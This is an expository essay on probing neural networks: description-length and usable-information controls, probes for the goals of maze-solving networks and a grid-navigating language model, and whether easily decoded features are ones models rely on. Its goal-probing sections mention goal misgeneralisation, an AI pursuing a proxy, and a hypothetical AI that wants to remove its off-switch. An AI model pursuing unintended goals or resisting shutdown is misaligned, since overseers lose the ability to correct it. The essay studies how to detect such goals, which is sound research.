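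In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels, each one of K classes, without any probe. Both then fit the same probe to those labels and use it to encode the next block, refit on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes 1 bit to encode before the probe has learned the concept and 0.2 bits afterwards. If learning takes 100 examples, the description length is 100 + 9,900 × 0.2 = 2,080 bits. If it takes 5,000 examples, the description length is 6,000 bits, even though the final probes are equally accurate. Description length therefore measures how easily a probe can extract the concept.

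Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context layer, the probe was 96.3% accurate on random tags and 93.7% accurate on real ones. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings at this layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

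"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" also tests a variational code, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights and prunes units that save fewer bits than they use. On ELMo's second layer, the pruned probe kept 75 and 41 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, and 308 and 481 for random ones. The results agreed closely with those from the online code, so needing few examples and needing a small probe seem to reflect the same regularity in the activations.

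Description length also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. On a second part-of-speech dataset, probes were 97.8% accurate on the first trained layer and 95.7% accurate on its untrained counterpart, but the online code was about 50% longer for the untrained layer (294 kilobits against 192). A concept can still have a short description because it is obvious in the input, and checking for that requires a different control.

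### What the input gives away

The simplest check is to fit a probe to the input itself. For text, experimenters often use TF-IDF, which represents a passage by its word counts and gives more weight to rare words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this baseline for one of its moral-content probes and requires the probe on the model's activations to beat it by at least 10 percentage points.

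Word counts miss paraphrase and word order, so a tougher baseline uses a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector summarising its meaning. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a post on probing for preferences in Google's Gemma-3-27B, compares the model's activations with the output of the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The encoder has no access to Gemma's preferences, so whatever it predicts must come from the task description. A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters is too weak. The objection is fair, since a model with 27 billion parameters will capture the meaning of a task description better whether or not it has preferences. The post also probes the base version of Gemma, from before instruction training, whose language ability is much closer to that of the instruction-trained model.

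A probe can also rely on topic. If Gemma prefers mathematics, a probe can predict many of its preferences by learning only to recognise mathematics. The post therefore fits the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tests it on the remaining one. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control for probes that detect whether a character in a story acted intentionally, freely or with foreknowledge. Its controlled stories come from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and it tests each probe on a type left out of that probe's training set. It also fits separate probes for Chinese and English, because otherwise a story in the test set could have its translation in the training set.

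Testing a probe on held-out topics rules out only shortcuts that differ between topics. If the preferred tasks are shorter in every topic, a probe that detects length will still pass this test. To rule this out, the experimenter has to match the tasks on length or vary length independently of preference.

### Usable information

A model's raw input always has at least as much mutual information with a concept as any activation computed from it, so a probe's score should not be read as the amount of information an activation contains about the concept. Nora Belrose raised this objection to researchers who, in 2023, had probed maze-solving agents for their targets and described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information. The researchers accepted the objection and added the correction to their post.

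A probe measures how much information a computationally limited reader can get out of the activation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call this usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message, for example, has almost none for a reader who can't break the code.

To make this precise, they fix a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

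H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f(Y given X) ]

The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and measures the information a linear probe can extract when V contains only linear probes. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so if the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activation contains 0.7 bits of linearly usable information.

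A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, shows where a probe's improvement comes from:

probe's loss = label entropy − mutual information + probe's approximation error

The label entropy is the same at every layer and the mutual information cannot rise, so if the best linear probe's loss falls from one layer to the next, its approximation error must have fallen.

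For a model's preferences, the consequence is rather odd. If a model's fitted utility for a task depends only on the task's text, then the text contains all the information about that utility, because anyone with a copy of the model could work it out. Finding that the activations "contain" the preference is therefore no discovery. What matters is how much a limited reader gains from the activations over what the same reader could get from the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure that captures this. With Z for the activation and W for a baseline such as a text encoder's output, it is

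H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W and Z)

An experimenter can estimate how much predictive information the activation adds to the baseline by fitting one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and activation together, then comparing their losses on held-out data.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | With so many dimensions, a boundary fits any labels | Accuracy is high in training and near chance on new examples |
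| Shuffled labels | The procedure leaks, or the best layer won by luck | Probes on shuffled labels score about as high as the real one |
| Random label for each word or template | The probe memorises recurring items | Selectivity is near zero |
| Description length | The probe reaches its accuracy only with great effort | Real labels need as long a code as random ones |
| Untrained network | The architecture carries the input forward | The untrained copy scores as well as the model |
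| Network trained for another target | Any competent network would encode the concept | Both networks score alike |
| Raw input or text encoder | The concept is plain from the input | The baseline matches the activations |
| Held-out topics | The probe recognises topics | Accuracy falls to chance on a new topic |

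## Probing navigating agents for the target they seek

Navigating agents suit a first attempt at probing for goals because the target is a place, it changes between mazes, and anyone can check where the agent ends up. A 2023 study probed small networks that had learned to solve mazes from pictures, and a 2026 study probed a language model that moves through a grid drawn in text. Both started from the concern that an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Some mathematical work now supports that concern.

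### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows everything an agent does in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. They assume that the agent has a model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of each action in the first environment, and that the agent picks the action with the best expected outcome.

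The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. Two world models fit the training data exactly, including how the results varied with blood pressure. One predicts that B will work for 80% of these new patients and A for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has, so nobody can say which treatment it will prescribe.

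The AI pursues the same outcome in both cases, so differences in belief alone can produce the ambiguity. Uncertainty about the goal adds to the ambiguity. Bellot and colleagues measure the advantage that the AI expects from choosing B over A on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI is optimising the measured outcome, its training behaviour implies that this advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. If it has instead learned to pursue a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to the outcome, every value is possible. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns that something in its environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any action.

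The theorems apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. They are a reason to look inside the agent, though they don't show that a probe will find anything useful there.

### Three maze networks

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) examined the internals of networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for a paper on goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Each network controls a mouse in a maze, takes a picture of the whole maze as input, and was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese. The networks are convolutional, so their activations form small grids, called channels, in which each cell corresponds roughly to a place in the picture.

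Colognese and Jose compared three maze-solving networks. The cheese network trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region at the top right, and it reaches the cheese fairly consistently in new mazes. The top-right network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, and in new mazes it goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. The third network had the same architecture with random weights. The two trained networks are useful to compare because both were rewarded for reaching cheese, but only the first learned to go after it.

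The experimenters ran about 1,500 mazes through each network and fitted two kinds of linear probe. A full-image probe takes all of a layer's activations and predicts a coordinate, such as how far to the right the cheese lies. A convolutional probe looks at one cell at a time and predicts whether the cheese is in it. The convolutional probe is much less prone to overfitting because it has fewer weights and more examples. For instance, one layer halfway through these networks has 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, so a full-image probe on that layer has 32,768 weights to fit to about 1,500 mazes. A convolutional probe has 128 weights, and each maze supplies 256 cells. Colognese and Jose rely mainly on the convolutional scores.

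The convolutional probes did well at finding the cheese in the early layers, as expected, since the cheese is visible in the picture. In the middle and later layers, probe scores for the cheese network stayed above those for the other two networks. The untrained network's scores never fell to the chance level of 0.5, and they jumped wherever residual connections add earlier activations back in.

In a second experiment, Colognese and Jose added a red gem to the cheese network's mazes. In the middle and later layers, probes could find the cheese and the mouse, but they located the gem about as poorly as in the untrained network. At the input layer, the gem is harder for a probe to find than the cheese. This alone does not seem to explain the result, because the mouse is even harder to find there, yet probes locate it easily in the later layers.

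### From late layers to an objective

Colognese and Jose use the following argument to infer an internal objective from probe scores. The cheese network reaches the cheese without backtracking, so it must already be using the cheese's location at each fork, and that location must appear in the activations wherever the network selects a move. The network doesn't need to represent objects that don't affect the move. So if an object is still decodable at that depth, its location is probably part of the network's criterion for choosing a move.

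The argument depends mainly on the top-right network. An untrained network can't solve mazes, and that alone could explain its low scores. The top-right network solves them well, so its low scores show that skill at mazes is not enough to keep the cheese decodable in late layers. In terms of Bayes' rule, its scores estimate how often a probe would find the cheese in a competent network that does not pursue it. But this estimate comes from only one network, and Colognese and Jose call the experiments an initial exploration.

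The argument also relies on an assumption, based on the architecture, that the part of the network that selects actions lies in the middle or later layers, because the researchers had no way to locate it. The top-right network may never have learned to recognise cheese, since the corner predicted the reward just as well in its training. The comparison might then separate networks that can recognise cheese from networks that can't. A harder test would use a network that had to locate the cheese for some other purpose, such as going round it.

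The late layers encode the mouse's position as well as the cheese's. The network needs both to find a path, and it takes prior knowledge of mazes to tell which one is the target. Colognese and Jose concede that their criteria cannot separate an objective from other information that the network uses to choose actions.

### Seeking, avoiding and the top-right corner

A more basic problem is that the probe can't tell a mouse that seeks cheese from one that flees it. Let c be the position of the cheese, s the square that a move leads to, and d(s, c) the distance between them. Then

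seeking: choose the move that minimises d(s, c)

avoiding: choose the move that maximises d(s, c)

Both mice need c to the same precision. The probe's label is c in both cases, so its accuracy can be identical. Whether the mouse approaches or retreats depends on what later computation does with c, which the probe does not measure.

Watching one run is enough to tell whether a mouse seeks or avoids something, but the distinction is harder to make in the cases that motivated the work. In Colognese and Jose's example, an AI that wants to remove its off-switch would need to represent where the switch is and how people guard it. An AI that takes great care never to touch the switch would need to represent much the same things. They suggest that telling the two apart may require either observing their behaviour or understanding in detail how the network selects actions.

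Probes for the top-right corner showed that all three networks also tracked its location. Because a probe finds the corner whether or not a network is heading there, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the result gives little evidence that the top-right network had learned the unintended goal of reaching the corner. The method works for cheese because a network can ignore cheese when it has another goal, whereas all three networks track the corner regardless of their goals.

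Finally, the experimenters had to know the candidates in advance. Their illustrative detection rule uses one probe fitted for the cheese and one for the gem, and stops the model if the gem scores higher. On the top-right network, this rule could identify the target as the cheese or the gem, but never as the corner. They report that the method "somewhat works" with a yellow star in place of the gem, but give no details. The star is a more interesting rival because it shares the cheese's colour.

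### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already changed the activations of a closely related network and watched where the mouse went. They mainly studied a different network from the same family of 15 as those Colognese and Jose probed, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Turner, who wrote the essay on reward, supervised the project.

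This network has no single target. In new mazes it sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes towards the corner and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, and used three distances to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance, which is odd for an agent trained to walk through mazes. A probe that locates the cheese would not predict in which of these mazes the agent will go to it.

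They visually identified 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly through the cheese's location, with some influence from other features.

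They also set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the channels, to +5.5. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This shows that this network seeks cheese rather than avoids it, because a mouse avoiding cheese would have moved away from that location.

The control was only partial. Mini and colleagues scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gives to each step of the direct route, so that long routes are not penalised for their length. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The mouse was hardest to send to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

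They also took the activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese from view. Adding the vector did nothing. The vector therefore looks more like a belief that there is cheese in a certain place, which the network then acts on, than a measure of how much the mouse wants cheese. If it were such a measure, we would expect adding it to make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. How the network weighs cheese against the corner seems to depend on something else. Adding a second vector, computed from mazes with a more accessible corner, drew the mouse to the corner, though subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

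### A language model on a text grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues directly addressed the distinction between belief and goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out reasoning before it answers. The prompt shows a grid of symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall, and tells the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model replies with one move, receives the updated grid, and moves again. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes.

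Judged by its moves alone, the model behaves like an agent of limited ability that is trying to reach G. It makes more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Keys affected the model's behaviour even when they had no use. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

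Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The prompt may also contribute, since for these grids it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that overapplies this instruction would look much like one that prefers keys.

### Reading the map

To find where the model represents objects as being, the experimenters read the residual stream at the last three tokens before the reasoning begins. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map. The non-linear probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units, was correct about 70% of the time.

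The table shows the probe accuracies by grid size, from the conference poster, and the paper's scores for the model's moves. All figures are percentages.

| Grid | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | True errors that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4 | 20.3 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
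| 11 × 11 | 74.7 | 31.6 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7 | 27.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

The paper's text differs slightly from the poster, giving the two accuracies for 11 × 11 grids as 75.7% and 39.1%. The linear probe's accuracy is below 40% in both.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its map non-linearly. The comparison does not really show this, because of how they supplied the coordinates. For a cell at (x, y) and an activation h, a linear probe gives each label the score

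w · h + u x + v y + b

with separate weights for each label. Within one grid h is fixed, so each score is a flat, tilted surface over the grid, and the winning label can change only along straight lines. The decoded map can therefore contain at most one convex patch per label. It could not even show the ring of wall around the edge of a grid, however cleanly the model encoded it. A fairer test would fit a separate linear probe for each cell. The paper's own results for the distance between agent and goal, which is a single number and needs no coordinates, point the same way. There the linear probe explained 42% of the variance before reasoning and the non-linear one 40%.

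The decoded maps are blurry. The non-linear probe finds the goal's true cell 83–99% of the time, but it also labels several neighbouring cells as the goal, so most of the cells it labels this way are wrong. Some of this blur may come from the probe's training data, in which the experimenters repeated the rare labels until they were as common as the others. The cell the probe rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

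### Scoring moves against what the agent believes

Suppose the goal is two cells to the right of the agent, and the agent moves up. On the true grid, this is an error. The agent might be seeking something else, or it might represent the goal in the wrong place. If the decoded map puts the goal two cells above the agent, the second explanation looks better, because moving up would bring the agent closer to the goal if that map were correct.

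Arghal and colleagues applied this reasoning at every step. They took the likeliest agent and goal cells from the decoded map, computed the shortest routes on that map, and checked whether the model's actual move lay on one. On average 82.5% of moves did. They also computed what they call recovery:

recovery = errors on the true grid that are optimal on the decoded map / all errors on the true grid

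Recovery averaged 57.9%, which they take to mean that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The method improves on testing whether the goal's location is decodable, but the numbers are less impressive than they look. On average 86.9% of the moves were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid predicts the model's behaviour better than the decoded map of its supposed beliefs does. The paper also reports the reverse of recovery, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that are right on the true grid. This was 86.6% on 7 × 7 grids and 61.1% on 15 × 15 grids. Combining these figures with the table gives the share of all moves on which the two maps disagree. On the smallest grids, about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the true grid and about 1.3% only on the decoded map. On the largest,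 the two shares were nearly equal, at about 13% each. So on small grids most of the discrepancies are probably the probe's mistakes and not the model's. The paper attributes such mistakes to picking the single likeliest cell from a blurry map. Allowing several candidate cells raised the scores, but each extra candidate also gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

Some recovery will also happen by luck. On open ground, a goal that lies diagonally from the agent makes two of the four moves optimal, so a random move has roughly an even chance of being right for a randomly misplaced goal. In a maze, usually only one move is right. Recovery was 88.4% on the sparsest grids that had any walls and 37.4% in full mazes, as expected if luck accounts for part of it. A useful baseline would shift the goal by the same distance in a random direction and measure how many errors the resulting map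 explains.

### What changes after the model has reasoned

The decoded map was 75% accurate before the model reasoned but only 60% accurate at the end of its reasoning, just before it states its move. The goal and the agent both became harder to find, but the next move became easier to predict. A separate probe for the model's coming moves got the next one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

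Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning turns a broad picture of the grid into a decision. That seems plausible, though information about the grid may be lost only at the tokens the probe reads. The grid is still in the model's context, so later layers can look it up again without a copy stored at those tokens. Timing matters when probing for a target, because a probe applied only at the moment of action would have found a weaker trace of the goal even though the model was about to step towards it.

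They also tried to change the model's moves by patching in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. The two grids in each pair called for different moves, and the model handled both correctly. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether at the grid's tokens or at the tokens the probes had read. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model kept that move in all 144 cases, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

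Editing one activation in the maze network could redirect the mouse, but nobody has shown that this model uses the map the probe reads. The paper's explanation is that the information is spread over many layers. Overwriting the grid's tokens at every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so its success is weak evidence about the map in particular.

### A location, not a motive

What an agent does depends on both what it believes and what it wants, so its behaviour alone is evidence only about the two in combination. The 2026 design assumes a fixed goal, estimates the agent's beliefs with a probe, and tests whether its moves make sense given both. In principle, this can distinguish a confused agent from one with a different goal. Researchers can also address the seek-or-avoid problem by scoring the same moves on the same decoded map under "reach G" and under "avoid G". A model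 that avoided G would score badly under the first goal and well under the second.

The key would have been a good case for this test. If the model steps towards a useless key while the decoded map puts the goal near the key, its representation of the goal's location is wrong. If the map puts the goal in the right place and the model still goes to the key, it is heading for the key itself. The probe in this study had no label for keys, so which explanation is correct remains open.

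The study assumes the goal because the prompt states it. The model has to find the letter G to follow the instruction, and the probe can decode G's rough position from the activations at the tokens just before the reasoning. It could presumably do so too if the prompt told the model to stay away from G. The probe finds only a location, so the motive has to be inferred from the prompt and the moves. To look for the motive itself, one could keep the grid the same, change the instruction from "reach G" to "avoid G" or "reach K", and probe for whatever changes in the activations.

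## Whether an easily decoded feature is a feature the model relies on

If models tended to rely on the features that are easiest to decode, decoding the goal's position from a language model that navigates a grid would be better evidence that the model uses that position. Researchers have tested this tendency mainly on grammar and sentiment in language models. They found that a feature's extractability before a round of training predicts fairly well whether the model will come to rely on it, but its decodability after training is weak evidence that the model does.

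### Two features that predict the same label

The question arose from a puzzle about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a specific task) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The tuned model classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. Relying on shared words had worked well in training, where 90% of the pairs with such overlap were labelled "entailment". Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so a better feature was available.

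Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict when this happens. They call the feature that determines the correct label the target, t, and a feature that merely tends to accompany it the spurious feature, s. They measured two quantities:

relative extractability = description length of s / description length of t

evidence against s = share of training examples that contain s without t

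Easier features have shorter description lengths, so a high ratio means that the target is relatively easy.

In a synthetic test, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the target's description length was about a thousand times the spurious feature's. In that case, the network failed to learn that only the target mattered, even when a large share of the examples showed this.

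Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 20 sets of generated English sentences. The target feature was a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a property such as sentence length. For each set, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples that led to near-perfect performance. The easier the target was to decode relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

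The experimenters measured these description lengths by letting all the model's weights change while it learned each feature on its own, not by training a probe on frozen activations. In effect, they used how fast a model learns a feature alone to predict how readily it learns that feature in competition, which makes the correlation less surprising. They also note that they have not shown that extractability causes reliance. To show that, someone would have to make a feature easier to extract and check whether the tuned model relies on it more.

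Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, used a setup closer to ordinary probing. They took small networks that had learned to compute both an easy feature and a hard one, and trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label. Both features predicted the label equally well. The classifiers relied on them about equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly on the easy one as both became stronger.

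A model may be able to use a feature long before it does so by default. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and "the" before "a" (the superficial rule). Versions pretrained on relatively little text could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted, but they followed the superficial rule when both did. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with any regularity when both fitted.

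### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test using reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above six and for negative text otherwise, as scored by a separate sentiment classifier. The spurious feature was the word "review", which appeared before the high ratings in training.

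When the target feature and the spurious feature always occurred together in training, the tuned model earned more reward on prompts that separated them if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets also required more counterexamples. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the model did well on prompts containing only the spurious feature once counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts, respectively.

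I would not put much weight on the 50% figure. With that many counterexamples, the model's reward dropped sharply on prompts that contained both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model would score well on the counterexamples without using the target, because negative text is correct there. Results on prompts with only the target were mixed across tasks. The experimenters also discarded training runs that did not reach a good policy, and they tested only one pair of features at a time.

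### Features that a model encodes without needing them

Another test is to remove any reason for a model to use a feature and check whether a probe still finds it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this with verb tense in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. From a large dataset for the same entailment task, they kept about 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing by encoding tense, because tense never varies. They trained a second group of models on the same number of pairs of mixed tense.

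In one type of network, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on models that had no use for tense and 82.9% accurate on models that needed it. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for other networks and for probes of whether a sentence's subject or object was singular. High probe accuracy was therefore about as likely when a model had no use for the feature as when it needed it, which means the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

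Most of the information about tense came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but the two groups of models still scored almost the same.

Tense is useful for language in general, so Ravichander and colleagues also tested a feature with no use. They trained networks to classify whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes predicted whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded the c less well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep useless information.

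These probes had a hidden layer and the networks predated transformers, but a similar problem arises in BERT. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček started from evidence that every word's representation encodes whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. By changing the representations, they found that BERT uses this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it. Existing probing measures could not pick out those words. Results like these motivate methods such as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues' amnesic probing, which removes a property from the representations and measures the effect on behaviour.

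### Training a model to ignore a feature

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, mostly found that training a model to rely less on a feature made the feature easier to extract. This suggests that how easily a feature can be decoded does not track how much the model relies on it.

They studied methods for stopping BERT from relying on shortcuts such as word overlap. These methods use a second, weaker model that picks up the shortcut. One of them then trains the main model with the loss

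−(1 − p_weak)^γ × log p_main

where p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label. Suppose γ is 2. An example on which the weak model gives the correct label 90% gets a weight of 0.01, and one on which it gives 20% gets a weight of 0.64. Training therefore concentrates on the examples where the shortcut fails.

The experimenters fitted linear probes for whether two sentences overlapped. The table gives the compression, which is the bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the bits needed with one. A higher figure means overlap is easier to extract. The last column shows how often the model correctly rejects overlapping pairs in which one sentence does not follow from the other.

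| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Correct on misleading pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned with the loss above | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

Raising γ, which penalises the shortcut more heavily, made overlap easier still to extract.

The correlation between extractability and improvement on misleading examples was positive in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset (0.29 to 0.76) but negative in the seventh (−0.26), and each correlation was computed from only six to eight models. On a second dataset, two of the methods made BERT more accurate on misleading pairs while overlap became slightly harder to extract.

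A likely explanation, which Mendelson and Belinkov did not test, is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. If so, the debiased model still uses overlap, perhaps as a cue to compare the sentences more carefully. A probe would find overlap whether the model follows it or discounts it.

### Strong and weak representations of equally useful features

A network can also represent one feature much more strongly than another even though it computes both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both features without error on new lists.

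To measure strength, the experimenters ran a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activations h from the feature f. With the means subtracted,

strength = 1 − E‖h − W f‖² / E‖h‖²

The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Representations were also weaker for features that were rare in training and for features that a transformer had to report later in its output.

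The weaker representation mattered just as much to the output. Adding or subtracting the direction for either feature flipped the network's answer about that feature, and only extremely large shifts also changed its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because the activations for "odd" and "even" were closer together.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Dropout combined with a common training algorithm slightly favoured the hard feature. In general, though, methods that look for the largest patterns in the activations may miss features the model depends on. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its outputs for the hard one were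 no better than chance.

### How both sets of results can hold

How strongly a feature is represented before training can predict whether the model relies on it, even when how well it can be decoded afterwards does not. For example, suppose a frozen network stores an easy feature as +3 or −3 on one coordinate and a hard feature as +1 or −1 on another, with no noise. A linear probe can decode both perfectly.

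Now someone trains a linear classifier on these activations by gradient descent, starting from zero weights, on examples in which the two features always agree. Every example is (3, 1) or (−3, −1), so every step changes the weights by a multiple of (3, 1), and the final weights are proportional to (3, 1). When the features later disagree, as in (3, −1), the classifier's score is proportional to

3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8

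Whenever the two features conflict, the score has the same sign as the easy feature. This could have been predicted by comparing their strengths beforehand. But a probe fitted afterwards still decodes the hard feature perfectly, because training the classifier did not change the activations.

Fine-tuning a whole network changes its activations, so real cases are less clear-cut, but the experiments on tense suggest that training often leaves unused features in place. In Bayesian terms, how easily a feature could be extracted before training should affect the prior odds that the trained model relies on it. The likelihood ratio from decoding the feature after training is often close to 1, so it barely changes those odds.

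### When pretraining gives a feature a head start

Recent theory suggests that even the first half of this depends on the network. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very simple network whose output is a weighted sum of input features. Each feature's effective weight β comes from multiplying weights in two layers. When many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the set that minimises a penalty whose form depends on how large the weights were at the start of pretraining and of fine-tuning.

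Suppose two features always agree in the fine-tuning data, so any two effective weights that add up to 1 fit it. Suppose also that pretraining gave the features effective weights β_pre of 1 and 0.1. The theory's three limiting cases then give different answers.

| What training minimises | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Sum of β² / β_pre | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| Sum of β² | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum of the absolute values of β | Any split between 0 and 1 does equally well |

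The network favours the feature that mattered in pretraining only under the penalty in the top row. In intermediate cases, it reuses pretrained features and tends to rely on few of them, but Anguita and colleagues prove that it cannot do both fully. If larger networks behave similarly, extractability after pretraining will predict reliance in only some of them.

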